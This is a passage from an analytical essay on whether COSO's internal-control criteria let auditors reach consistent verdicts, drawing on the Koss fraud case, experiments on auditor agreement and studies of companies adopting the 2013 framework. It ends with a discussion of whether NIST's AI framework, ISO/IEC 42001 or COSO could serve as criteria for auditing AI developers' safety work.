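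The SEC also alleged that many ordinary controls were missing. The chief executive had to approve any invoice of $5,000 or more, but the two women got around this with bank transfers and cashier's cheques, some for more than $100,000. Sachdeva could sign cheques, approve transfers, approve the bank reconciliations and maintain the ledger. Koss did not regularly reconcile its bank accounts, and when it did, one of the same two women did the work. The accounting system was almost thirty years old and kept no record of who had made an entry. In October 2009 alone, seventeen transfers totalling about $1.5 million paid Sachdeva's charge card bills. An independent person who compared the bank statements with the ledger would have had a good chance of noticing these payments.

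Two people did collude, but the alleged gaps suggest they had few working controls to defeat. Koss later consented to a judgment without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations, according to NYU Law's record of the case. It had already conceded in an amended annual report that its controls "were not effective in that they failed to timely detect and prevent" the scheme. That conclusion was probably right, but the reasoning is poor, because it would make every missed fraud proof of bad controls. The missing reconciliations are much better evidence that Koss's controls were ineffective.

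Shareholders also had no auditor's opinion on the controls. Koss noted that, as a smaller company, it did not have to obtain one.

### What failure rates can tell us about the criteria

A single case can show that managers reached the wrong conclusion, but judging the criteria requires results from many companies. Some of these look encouraging. Hood (2026), citing the data firm Ideagen Audit Analytics, reports in *Financial restatements drop 18%* that company restatements fell by almost a fifth in 2025, continuing a long decline.

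Better controls could explain the decline, but so could fewer public companies, simpler transactions or less success at finding errors. Any count omits undiscovered errors, and a count limited to amended filings also omits some corrected ones. Macy's, for example, explains on its *Quarterly Results* page that it revised its figures for fiscal 2021 to 2023 without amending the original reports.

A better test would compare companies that reported effective controls with similar companies that did not, and follow both for several years. If material errors were later found equally often in both groups, investors could learn very little about the risk of error from the verdict. If errors were much rarer among the "effective" companies, the verdict would have some value, but the difference might be due to the definition of a material weakness, the auditors' work or the managers' honesty rather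 than to COSO's framework. Nearly every company uses COSO, so there is no sizeable group using other criteria to compare them with.

The Macy's case has the same ambiguity. COSO's principles covered the faults that the company eventually found, so managers may have misapplied the principles. But the principles may also be so general that a careful manager could apply them and reasonably conclude that the same controls were effective.

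## Whether different assessors reach the same conclusion

The most direct test of whether COSO's principles are too general is to give several assessors the same facts about a company and compare their conclusions. Leech and Gupta predicted in 2005 that the conclusions would differ. If they often do, the framework fails the SEC's requirement of reasonably consistent measurement, no matter how many companies use it.

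Researchers were running experiments of this sort in the 1970s, well before COSO wrote its framework. Most of the experiments concern a single process, such as payroll, rather than a whole company.

### Measuring agreement

The basic method is to give each assessor the same written case, keep the assessors apart and compare their answers. When the answers are ratings, researchers often calculate a correlation, which measures whether two assessors' ratings rise and fall together. Suppose two auditors rate the controls of the same four companies out of 5. The first gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their correlation is 1, the maximum, although the second auditor always rates one point lower. If a company needs a 3 to pass, they disagree about whether the second company passes.

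For yes-or-no verdicts, a common measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two auditors examine the same 100 companies. Each calls 90 effective and 10 ineffective, and they give the same verdict on 88. Random verdicts in the same proportions would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. The auditors agreed on only 4 of the 16 companies that at least one of them called ineffective. Kappa is more useful here than the raw agreement rate because investors care most about the companies that might fail.

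Some researchers measure agreement by the spread of the ratings or the average gap between them. *Information Integration in Audit Planning* (Kerr, 1989) used both correlations and average gaps. Comparing the averages of two groups is much less informative, because five auditors who all give a 3 have the same average as five who give 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5.

Assessors can also agree and all be wrong. Morton and Felix (1990), in *Assessing Control Risk*, explain that the correct decision at each stage of an audit is generally unknown, so researchers use agreement as a stand-in for quality. They add that auditors defending a decision in court often do much the same, calling expert witnesses to show that other auditors would have thought it prudent.

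### The same payroll, rated by 128 auditors

Haron (1996), in *Internal and External Auditors*, sent payroll cases to 64 external and 64 internal auditors in Britain, paired by experience, seniority and qualifications. Each case was a completed questionnaire showing which of eight controls the company had. One control was to check the names on the payroll against the personnel department's list of current employees. The auditors rated each system from extremely weak to extremely strong. Haron did not ask them to rate it against COSO's components.

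Agreement between auditors seemed good. Everyone rated the same six systems, and the average correlation between two auditors' ratings was 0.82 among external auditors and 0.81 among internal auditors. Haron lists five earlier experiments in which external auditors evaluated controls, with average correlations between 0.16 and 0.70. She also cites Hoffman and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.38 among radiologists in 1968.

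But the way Haron built the cases made a high correlation likely. The weakest system had two controls, and each stronger one had all the controls of the one before, plus more. Anyone who thinks more controls are better would put the six systems in the same order. Suppose one auditor awards half a point per control, giving ratings of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. Another thinks an incomplete system is nearly worthless and gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 5. The correlation between their ratings is 0.81, about the same as the average in Haron's experiment. With a pass mark of 2, they would disagree about whether three of the six systems pass.

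The ratings themselves show more disagreement than the correlations do:

| Controls in place | External auditors' average | Internal auditors' average | Spread of the gaps within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 2.24 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 2.66 | 2.56 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 2.91 | 2.79 | 1.35 |
| 8 | 4.70 | 4.72 | 1.02 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between the two auditors in each pair. If the differences follow a bell curve, about a third of the pairs differed by more than this. Adding a fifth control raised the external auditors' average rating by roughly a quarter of a point, but many pairs differed by more than a point and a half. The rating of a middling system therefore depended more on the auditor than on whether the company had the fifth control.

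In another part of the experiment, each pair received its own combination of the eight controls. Haron found that five of the controls explained about 40 percent of the variation in the external auditors' ratings and 37 percent in the internal auditors'. The rest presumably came from differences between auditors, combinations of controls that the model left out, and chance.

The results closest to an audit verdict come from two yes-or-no questions about the payroll system. When asked whether the system could achieve its control objectives, 52 of the 64 external auditors and 42 of the 64 internal auditors said yes. From these figures, two external auditors picked at random would agree about 69 percent of the time and two internal auditors about 54 percent, which is little better than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Agreement was somewhat higher, at 78 percent for external auditors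 and 63 percent for internal auditors, on whether the system could prevent or detect material errors, which is closer to the Section 404 question.

These percentages are low for professionals reading the same page about an ordinary payroll. They are the best support here for the critics' prediction, but they come from one system, and the auditors had no shared definition of how much control was enough. Such a definition might have brought their judgments closer together.

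Haron also presented the full set of eight controls in three ways. In the checklist version, the auditors saw eight ticks and gave an overall rating. In the second, they first judged how well each control met five objectives, such as completeness. In the third, they first judged how well each control would prevent or detect material errors. The checklist ratings averaged 4.7. With the other two methods, the averages for the same controls were between 3.4 and 3.6, and the spread of the gaps within pairs rose from about 1.0 to about 1.5.

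Assessors agreed more with the checklist partly because ratings near the top of a scale have little room to differ. But the drop of more than a point matters for anyone who hopes to make criteria measurable by adding detail. Assessors using a checklist can agree that a control exists without asking what it achieves. When Haron's auditors had to consider what the controls achieved, they rated the system lower and disagreed more about it.

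### When auditors share a client but not a procedure

Two assessors can use the same criteria and still follow different steps. Morton and Felix tested whether this affects agreement, using 64 auditors from the "Big Six", the largest accounting firms of the day, who averaged more than five years' experience. Each auditor read about an invented client and rated, from 1 (lowest) to 5, the risk that its controls would miss a material error in the value of what its customers owed. COSO had not yet published its framework, so the experiment concerned the auditing standards of the time.

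About half the auditors followed an evidence procedure, which required them to rate the risk at the highest level unless they had enough evidence to justify a lower rating. The others followed a belief procedure and rated the risk as they believed it to be. For example, an auditor at the bicycle manufacturer who likes the look of its purchasing controls but has not tested them should give a high rating under the evidence procedure and a low one under the belief procedure. A reader who doesn't know which procedure she followed could easily misunderstand her rating.

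The researchers also varied whether the client's controls were strong or weak, and whether the auditors would see test results. This produced eight groups of seven to nine people. Ratings within each group varied a good deal, with standard deviations between about 0.6 and 1.2 on the five-point scale. In one group, everyone had the same instructions, the same client with weak controls and the same test results, yet ratings ran from 2 to 5. The belief procedure produced closer agreement in three of the four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real effect.

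The auditors did not follow the evidence procedure as written. Those who expected no tests should have rated the risk at or near 5, but their ratings averaged 3.5 for the strong client and just under 4 for the weak one. Morton and Felix suggest that the auditors may have counted the client's description as evidence, let their beliefs influence them or misunderstood the instructions. They distinguish agreement in principle, a shared understanding of how to make the assessment, from agreement in fact, the same final answer. These auditors had identical instructions but apparently lacked agreement in principle, so their different answers are unsurprising.

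The auditors' plans for further testing varied even more. Morton and Felix asked them how many customers they would ask to confirm what they owed. In the group whose risk ratings ranged from 2 to 5, the answers ranged from 25 to 125. Earlier experiments had found similar variation, and the researchers thought differences between firms' approaches to testing might explain it. Part of the inconsistency that companies complained about after 2004 may have had the same cause.

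Experience may help auditors agree. In Kerr's experiment on audit planning, more experienced auditors agreed more closely about how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Haron, however, found no significant effect of experience on agreement about payroll controls. Her task was simpler, and most of her auditors had already examined many payrolls, so experience had less room to improve agreement.

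### What can sway an assessor

Auditors who would agree about a control in isolation may disagree once they know something else about the company. In *An Experimental Examination of Factors That Influence Auditor Assessments of a Deficiency*, an experiment on controls over financial reporting, Gramling, O'Donnell and Vandervelde (2013) found that an unrelated material weakness and a known error in the accounts each influenced how effective auditors thought a control was and how likely they were to call its deficiency a material weakness. The auditors judged severity by the securities-law threshold and did not assess each of COSO's principles.

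Auditors are partly justified in considering the known error, since an error that got through is evidence about the controls that should have stopped it. Letting an unrelated weakness influence the assessment is harder to defend. Suppose two auditors examine the bicycle manufacturer's purchasing controls, and one has just found a material weakness in how the company values its pensions. That weakness has no bearing on whether a clerk can pay an invented supplier, but the auditor who found it may now judge the purchasing controls differently from her colleague.

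In what psychologists call a halo effect, a general impression colours particular judgements. According to *Audit Partner Evaluation of Compensating Controls* (2010), earlier research had found such effects when auditors already knew about a client's overall risk. COSO's templates are vulnerable to the same problem. They require an answer on each of seventeen principles, but an assessor who has formed a low opinion of the company may not judge each one independently. If so, two assessors with different first impressions could disagree on several principles at once.

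Another experiment, *A Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Implementation Evaluation of Internal Control Effectiveness Judgments*, seems to contradict the critics. The Virginia Tech study gave auditors and managers the same cases and asked them to judge whether the controls were effective, as Section 404 requires. The two groups' judgements did not differ significantly, and the order of the cases made no difference. The study concludes that managers and auditors with the same information and no guidance will reach similar judgements.

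That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The study compared groups, and individuals within each group could have disagreed widely even if the averages matched. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the groups agreed, especially if the groups were small. The result counts against the suspicion that managers are consistently more lenient than auditors, but the managers in the experiment were not judging their own companies, where they would have a reason to be lenient. Because participants had no guidance, the study did not test COSO's criteria.

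### Tone at the top

COSO treats the control environment as the foundation of the other components, and much of it depends on "tone at the top", the example directors and senior managers set. A bad tone can affect every account in the ledger, while a fault in one process, such as a missing check on invoices, affects only the accounts that process feeds. An assessor who followed COSO's text literally would probably treat the bad tone as more serious.

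By contrast, Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, found that internal auditors were less likely to call a deficiency a material weakness when it concerned tone at the top than when it concerned a specific process. Gramling and Schneider thought that this did not fully fit professional guidance. The case they gave the auditors also varied whether management or the audit committee had the main influence over the internal auditors.

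The auditors were also somewhat less likely to call the process fault a material weakness when management had the main influence over them. The researchers also found that oversight by the audit committee, which most people regard as best practice, might lead internal auditors to under-report a weakness in the committee itself. An internal auditor at the bicycle manufacturer, for example, would find it awkward to report that the directors who approve her budget never ask questions.

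The experiment is limited because the participants risked neither pay nor jobs, and the result comes from one company and one scenario. The process fault may have been the worse of the two. The definition of a material weakness may also have made the auditors' answer more likely, because it requires a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts. An auditor can say which payments might be wrong because of a missing invoice check, and by how much. This is harder with a domineering chief executive, because she has to imagine whom he might pressure and which figure that person might change, and she may be unable to name the error even if she considers his behaviour appalling.

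If that is the reason, COSO's more abstract principles are at a disadvantage whenever a company applies them under Section 404. The large accounting firms showed a similar preference for the concrete in their early attempt at a common method. IAS Plus' *Framework for evaluating internal control deficiencies* (2004) reports that nine of them jointly issued guidance on grading deficiencies for Section 404. Judging by its title, the guidance covers only process- and transaction-level exceptions and deficiencies. Leech and Gupta wrote that repeatability was still "often missing" even with that guidance available, though they gave no figures.

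There is only indirect evidence that assessors agree about process controls and disagree about tone. Haron's auditors ranked payroll systems in much the same order, but she did not ask them about the conduct of senior managers. Gramling and Schneider compared how severely auditors judged two kinds of fault, not how closely the auditors agreed. Assessors can also disagree about process controls. Haron cites a 1989 American experiment by Landry in which specialists in computer auditing evaluated controls over a computer system. The average correlations were only 0.49 for external auditors and 0.44 for internal auditors.

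Assessors might even agree more about tone if they all pass every company on integrity because they can't connect a poor attitude to a particular error. They would then agree 100 percent of the time, but kappa could not be calculated, because the agreement expected by chance would also be 100 percent and the formula would divide zero by zero. The criterion would look perfectly consistent but would not distinguish honest managers from dishonest ones. A fair test of an abstract principle therefore has to include companies that ought to fail it.

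Assessors might reach different conclusions about the company in COSO's sales bonus case, which fails Principle 5 on accountability. They would have to decide how much the bonuses matter, and Haron's payroll results suggest that assessors agree less at that step.

### The experiment still missing

None of these experiments used AI models as assessors, and none asked several assessors to apply COSO's seventeen principles to the same company. Leech and Gupta believed in 2005 that such a comparison, using the 1992 framework, would prove their prediction right. The SEC, which claims that the framework permits reasonably consistent measurement, and the critics, who claim that it doesn't, are therefore both relying on judgement.

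The existing experiments could overstate or understate how often auditors agree in real audits. They probably overstate agreement in one respect, because every participant receives the same facts, while real auditors have to find the facts and some miss them. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, studied confidential data from the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms and found that auditors sometimes fail to report material weaknesses because they never detect the relevant controls. They attribute this partly to weak incentives and a lack of expertise. Two auditors might interpret COSO identically and still disagree because only one discovered that the bicycle manufacturer's purchasing clerk can also release payments.

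Most experiments test people working alone, whereas real audits involve teams and reviewers. Haron lists a 1983 experiment by Trotman, Yetton and Zimmer in which the average correlation on control evaluations was 0.56 for individuals, 0.69 for teams of two and 0.79 for teams of three. Inspections may also make audit firms' conclusions more alike. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* argues that auditors have good reason to correct the faults inspectors find, since a bad inspection harms their pay and chances of promotion. But agreement that comes from a common inspector is not evidence that the criteria are clear, because it could disappear if the inspector's views changed, even with no change to COSO's text.

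The missing experiment would not be especially difficult to run. Researchers could write files on thirty invented companies, some with faults in their processes and others with faults in their managers' conduct, and give them to twenty experienced auditors. Each auditor would record a verdict on every principle and on the whole system. Researchers could then calculate kappa for each principle to see whether auditors agree less about integrity than about policies and procedures. Half the auditors could work without the points of focus, to test whether COSO's extra detail improves consistency.

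AI models could read the same files at far lower cost, but copies of one model might agree because they had the same training rather than because the criteria are clear. Researchers would learn more by comparing models from several developers with one another and with the auditors. They should also ask each assessor for reasons, since two assessors can fail the same company while disagreeing about which principles it failed to meet.

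## Whether companies assess against COSO or only name it

In an experiment, auditors work from the material the researchers give them. In practice, managers have to name a framework in the annual report, but a reader can't tell how much they used it. The bicycle manufacturer's finance director could write "COSO" in the report and base the whole assessment on her auditor's checklist. If most companies work that way, COSO's wording matters less than its critics and defenders suppose, because companies are judging their controls by something else.

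### What practitioners relied on in 2006

A year after he and Leech wrote to the SEC, Gupta published *Management's evaluation of internal controls under Section 404(a)*, a survey of how companies carried out their assessments. The 374 respondents worked at public companies of all sizes and included finance chiefs, controllers, internal auditors and compliance specialists. Of these, 62 percent relied mainly on Auditing Standard No. 2, which the PCAOB had written for auditors, and 38 percent referred to COSO. Fifty-seven percent did not think COSO alone gave them enough guidance.

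The shares for the auditing standard and COSO add up to 100 percent, so respondents may have had to choose one. If so, some who relied mainly on the standard probably also used COSO.

Gupta thought auditors might now doubt a client's claim to have assessed its controls in accordance with COSO. According to Accounting Today's *IMA Study Analyzes Internal Controls Implementation*, in his study he also asked COSO's board to reconsider whether the 1992 text was suitable for Section 404.

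With a random sample of 374, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, too small to change the result. Bias is a bigger concern. Gupta had already told the SEC that the framework was unsuitable, and the Institute of Management Accountants (IMA), which published the full study, was promoting its own guidance. People annoyed by the process may also have been more likely to respond.

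However, officials with no framework to promote had noticed the same thing. A submission to the SEC by IMA (2006) quotes the agency's chairman, Christopher Cox, as saying in May 2006 that "companies have been basing the assessment of their controls on AS2". In its concept release two months later, the SEC reported similar feedback and cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) that managers had no guidance as detailed as the auditors'.

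That explanation makes the result less damaging to COSO. Managers may have used the auditors' standard mainly for testing instructions, and because the PCAOB had based that standard on COSO, they were still using much of the framework indirectly. The survey is good evidence that COSO did not guide companies' procedures, but weaker evidence that companies ignored its criteria.

### The SEC's instructions for managers

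The SEC responded in June 2007 with guidance written for managers. *SEC's Guidance to Management on Evaluating Internal Control* (Posner, 2007) summarises its two main principles. Managers should evaluate whether their controls adequately address the risk that a material error in the accounts would not be prevented or detected. They should also let the level of risk determine how much evidence they gather about whether those controls work.

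The bicycle manufacturer's finance director would therefore start with the accounts and ask what could make each important figure wrong. The company might report steel tubing that a subcontractor no longer has. She would look for a control for this risk, such as a quarterly count, and could ignore controls that duplicate it. Since someone could steal the tubing and hide the loss, a person who doesn't run the warehouse should test the count. For a low-risk figure, such as prepaid rent, managers' ordinary supervision might be enough.

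She could do all of this without opening COSO's framework, but she would need it for the next step, because managers must also evaluate the company-wide elements that are necessary under their framework, such as the control environment. The SEC did not intend its guidance to replace a framework's account of what an effective system contains. But it considered many company-wide controls too indirect to deal with a particular risk by themselves. For example, an active audit committee is valuable, but its members do not count the tubing.

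In 2006 the SEC distinguished between a framework and instructions for using it. IMA took this as an admission that COSO's text was not complete enough for managers to reach consistent conclusions, though the SEC had not said that.

The guidance gave managers some independence from their auditors by letting the two test controls differently. The SEC also amended its rules so that following the guidance is one way to meet management's duty to evaluate controls. Posner doubted this would reassure companies that feared being second-guessed, because the guidance was so general. Some commenters had asked for a list of fraud risks, for example, but the SEC left one out to avoid encouraging a checklist mentality. COSO had made the same choice for much the same reason.

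The guidance is still in use. Deloitte's *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* reminds companies to consult it, particularly when they evaluate control deficiencies. Gupta's figures describe the first years of Section 404 and may not describe current practice, since the PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 in 2007.

### The switch to the 2013 text

COSO's 2013 revision was close to a natural experiment. It newly required companies to show that all the relevant principles were present and functioning, while the SEC's definition of a material weakness stayed the same. If COSO's text largely determines whether controls are judged effective, some judgments should have changed when companies adopted the new version.

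Companies with an auditor's opinion on their controls switched to the 2013 text much faster than companies with only a management report. The table shows the share of each group that reported using that text, according to Audit Analytics' *Adopting the 2013 COSO Framework* and its later updates.

| Fiscal year | Audited control opinion | Management's report only |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 82% | 37% |
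| 2015 | 96% | 51% |
| 2017 | More than 99% | 70% |

For fiscal 2017, Audit Analytics found only two companies with audited opinions that still named the 1992 text, and six that named no version.

These figures measure what companies wrote in their reports, which may differ from what they did. For fiscal 2014, more than 40 percent of the companies with only a management report named no framework, although the SEC's rule requires them to name one. Fewer than 1 percent of the audited companies failed to name one. At most 23 percent of the management-only group can have named the 1992 text. Outsiders could not know which framework, if any, the companies that named none had used. The next year, Audit Analytics found at least fifteen companies that had named the 1992 text for 2014 and then stopped naming any framework.

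An auditor has to use the same framework as management, so the two need to agree on which version to name. Without an auditor, a company can easily copy last year's paragraph into this year's report. Size may also explain part of the gap, because audited companies are generally larger and have more staff to do the work.

### What the SEC asked companies about their framework

By the time Audit Analytics reviewed the fiscal 2015 reports, the SEC had sent letters to more than 65 companies asking them to clarify which framework they had used. Nineteen of those companies had market values ranging from $83 million to $70 billion.

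One letter asked a company to state "which version, 1992 or 2013" it had used. A second noted that a company had named the 1992 and 2013 texts in different places, and asked it to disclose the correct one. The inconsistency may have been a clerical error, but a team that had just assessed its controls against seventeen new principles would probably have noticed the wrong edition in its report.

The SEC's staff did not ask in either letter how the company had applied the framework. The bicycle manufacturer could have satisfied the staff by adding "2013" to a sentence. The letters therefore enforce the duty to name a framework, which helps readers, but they put little pressure on a company to use it properly.

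### Companies that switched late

Audit Analytics also looked at the 250 companies that moved to the 2013 text between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2017. Of these, 162 reported ineffective controls in 2017, and 148 of them had done so the year before too. So at most 14 companies, fewer than 6 percent of those that switched, went from reporting effective controls to reporting ineffective ones.

This suggests that the new criteria did not cause many companies to fail, but it is a weak test. A company that couldn't satisfy the 1992 text was unlikely to satisfy a more explicit version a year later. The 88 companies that reported effective controls in 2017 would be more informative, but Audit Analytics does not say how many of them had failed the year before. These companies were also among the slowest to switch. Those that switched in 2014 may have prepared more carefully and fixed faults before they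 had to report.

Audit Analytics suggested that companies with ineffective controls may lack the resources either to fix them or to adopt a new framework. If so, a lack of resources explains both the poor controls and the continued use of the old framework, and anyone studying the new framework's effects has to account for it.

### Why better results may not be COSO's doing

The new text could look very effective even if it had no effect, because well-run companies may switch to it sooner. Suppose there are 100 well-run companies, 3 percent of which have a material weakness, and 100 badly run ones, 20 percent of which do. If 95 of the well-run companies but only 60 of the badly run ones switch promptly, about 10 percent of the prompt switchers will have a material weakness, compared with about 18 percent of the rest.

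Park, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Does Prompt Compliance with the COSO 2013 Framework Signal a Commitment*, studied 3,911 non-financial companies with audited control opinions in the first fiscal year after COSO withdrew its support for the 1992 text. Of these, 3,564 used the 2013 text and 347 still used the 1992 text. Material weaknesses were reported at 12.1 percent of the companies using the 1992 text and 4.8 percent of those using the 2013 text. Larger companies were more likely to have switched, and companies with many business segments were less likely.

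The choice of auditor mattered even more. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, audited 57.6 percent of the companies that kept the old text but only 14.1 percent of those that switched. That means about 28 percent of KPMG's clients in the sample had kept the 1992 text, compared with fewer than 5 percent of other companies. A COSO board member told the researchers that KPMG had not encouraged early adoption. Many companies evidently followed their auditor's advice about which edition to name. This fits Gupta's finding that auditors' methods had shaped the assessments ten years earlier.

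Park and colleagues tried to use this difference to separate the effect of the text from that of the kind of company that adopts it. A KPMG client may have kept the old text because of its auditor rather than because its managers were careless. Comparing such companies with others can help isolate the effect of the text, as long as having KPMG as auditor does not itself change the results. That assumption is doubtful here because the researchers studied how conservative the companies' accounts were, which auditors influence directly.

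Conservative accounts recognise likely losses sooner than likely gains. The bicycle manufacturer would write down a batch of rusting frames at once but wait for a sale before recording a profit. By one measure, the accounts of companies that had switched were more conservative by 1.1 percent of their assets. After the correction for selection, the difference fell to 0.6 percent and was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. On a second measure, the difference fell by more than a third but remained significant. On a third measure, it hardly changed, though that measure is an indirect score calculated from a company's size, debt and market value.

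The final version of the study, *Determinants and consequences of noncompliance with the 2013 COSO framework* (Park, Qin and colleagues, 2021), makes a more modest claim, reporting "some evidence" that accounts became more conservative at companies that switched, relative to those that didn't. It also found that investors seemed to trust unexpected earnings figures less at companies on the old text, and that regulators scrutinized these companies more. The investors' reaction doesn't show that updating the framework would have improved the controls, though they may have had good reason to be wary of a company that didn't update.

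### Technology controls and auditors' findings

The most promising evidence for the 2013 framework concerns technology. Tadesse, Rosa and Parker (2022), in *The adoption and consequences of COSO 2013*, found that companies with control problems, especially in computer systems, tended to adopt it late. After adopting it, these companies were less likely to report weaknesses in technology controls. The researchers also found evidence that adoption helped companies repair weaknesses.

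COSO's text could plausibly have caused this, because Principle 11 covers general controls over technology. The effect should be largest at companies that had no other guide for these controls. In 2014 a practitioner named Herrygers told the Journal of Accountancy that most public companies already used other frameworks for them, so little in Principle 11 was new to those companies. A small company that adopted late could have had more to learn.

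But the timing may be misleading. Suppose the bicycle manufacturer can't afford a technology manager in 2015, when former employees can still log in to its ledger. In 2017 it hires one, who removes their access and also updates the framework named in the annual report. A researcher would see the weakness disappear in the year the company adopted the 2013 text, although the new manager was responsible for both.

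Auditors' findings are also hard to interpret. Udeh (2020), in *Observed effectiveness of the COSO 2013 framework*, compared American companies that adopted the framework early, on time and late, all with audited control opinions. A conference version of the same title used a sample of 2,483 companies. Those that adopted on time continued to have fewer auditor-reported material weaknesses than those that adopted late, but their number of weaknesses rose marginally after adoption. Udeh suggests that the benefit may come gradually, as companies find faults and correct them.

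A rise in reported weaknesses can be good news if the new principles helped someone find faults that already existed. But PCAOB inspectors were also pressing auditors to do more work on controls at the time. In a 2015 speech, *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, PCAOB board member Franzel called the combination a "perfect storm". Inspectors had found faults in the control work of 16 percent of the Big Four audits they examined in 2010 and 36 percent in 2013.

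Adverse opinions rose from 3.4 percent of all control opinions in 2010 to 6.0 percent in 2014. The share had already reached 4.9 percent in 2013, before most companies switched to the new COSO framework, so the switch can't explain more than half of the increase. The rest could be due to the new framework, tougher inspections or both, and Franzel listed COSO's contribution among the questions for researchers.

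### What decides the verdict

Defenders of COSO can argue that it shapes assessments even when nobody consults it. The auditing standards draw on it, the SEC's guidance relies on a framework for the company-wide elements, and Macy's used wording close to COSO's principles to explain what had gone wrong with its controls. On this view, companies have absorbed the framework so thoroughly that few need to look at it.

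The critics argue that the auditing standard determines how much work companies do and the material-weakness threshold determines whether they pass. The rules make this likely, since only a material weakness prevents a conclusion that controls are "effective" under Section 404. COSO's 2013 framework could therefore change that conclusion mainly by leading someone to notice a material weakness.

Some evidence suggests that companies seldom worked seriously through COSO's principles. Franzel reported that SEC staff were surprised at how rarely managers identified a material weakness unless there had already been a material error. A team that worked through the principles seriously should find at least some weaknesses before a material error occurs, as an assessor at Macy's could have done. Even among audited companies that announced a restatement in 2014, more than 76 percent received a clean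 opinion on their controls that year, though some may have fixed the fault by year-end.

The critics have the better case on verdicts. COSO probably has more influence on which faults companies look for, especially in technology, but this is hard to tell from published figures because companies don't have to disclose deficiencies less severe than a material weakness. Researchers could learn much more from companies' internal records. For example, if the bicycle manufacturer recorded twelve minor deficiencies in its last assessment under the 1992 text and twenty in its first under the 2013 text, researchers could check whether the extra eight concerned subjects COSO had made more explicit, such as fraud and access to computer systems, or subjects the auditor had started asking about after a bad inspection.

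## Whether NIST's AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or COSO could serve for AI safety

Anyone who hires an auditor to report on an AI developer's safety work must first choose criteria. Three general texts are obvious candidates: the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and COSO's guidance on generative AI. Using an existing text avoids the years it takes to write a new benchmark, which also made COSO's framework attractive to the SEC in 2003. But all three cover the everyday management of AI in many kinds of organisations, while a safety auditor cares most about severe risks, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon.

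### NIST's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and covers organisations of any size that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists what an organisation should achieve, has four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities, training and culture. Executives, for example, take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.
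- Map covers what a system is for, whom it could harm, and how much risk the organisation will accept.
- Measure covers testing for safety, security, bias and other qualities, and recording any risks that nobody can measure.
- Manage covers using those measurements to monitor the risks and respond to them.

Each function breaks down into more specific outcomes. Some are easy to check. Map 1.5 calls for the organisation to decide and document its risk tolerance, and an auditor can ask to see the document. Others are harder to check, like COSO's control environment. Govern 4.1 calls for practices that foster a "safety-first mindset", which auditors would probably find as hard to judge as a chief executive's operating style.

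Organisations may also choose which outcomes to apply. Two developers could both say that they follow NIST's framework and have assessed quite different things.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) explains that its AI framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or industry guideline sets a tolerance, the organisation should define a reasonable one. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in contexts where people have not resolved how to specify a tolerance. Severe risks from advanced models may well be such a case.

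The same chapter mentions catastrophe in one sentence. It recommends safely stopping development and deployment of a system that presents unacceptable risks, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", until the organisation can manage them. But the chapter gives an auditor no test for deciding when a catastrophic risk is present.

NIST is revising its 2023 framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not make severe risks easier to measure. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* also lists two additions to the framework, a 2024 profile on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure.

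A separate NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is closer to what a safety auditor needs. It concerns uplift, meaning how much a model's help adds to what people can do, and NIST opened it for comment in November. "SI" stands for superintelligence. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use that word instead of "AI".

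### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It is a management-system standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, including governance, policies, risk management and documentation. A certification body sends auditors to check that the organisation conforms, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. Anthropic, for instance, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

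Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, explains that a certificate shows that the organisation has put a conforming management system in place, but not how any AI system behaves. A company could have excellent governance documents and still use a hiring model that discriminates, and an audit of its management system would not catch this.

A certificate may also cover only part of a business. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) direct auditors to confirm that a developer's outside assessments covered its training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. This check is useful because a certificate for a customer-service product would offer little assurance about how the developer trains its next model.

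Attestation can answer a narrower question than certification, and often a more useful one. A certification auditor assesses whether an organisation meets the standard's requirements, while an attestation practitioner gives an opinion on a particular claim. That claim could be about a single model, for example that it refuses at least 99 percent of a specified set of dangerous requests.

Brown recommends ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. It closely resembles the American attestation standards and also allows a "direct" engagement, in which the practitioner measures the subject instead of checking someone else's measurements. In such an engagement, an auditor could run the dangerous requests herself.

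An ISO 42001 certificate is not an attestation report, although the Cloud Security Alliance lists ISO 42001 as an example of one, alongside SOC 2 reports on computer security. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on specified controls. Certifiers do not assess a model's safety when they issue an ISO 42001 certificate, so readers cannot rely on it as an opinion on whether the model is safe.

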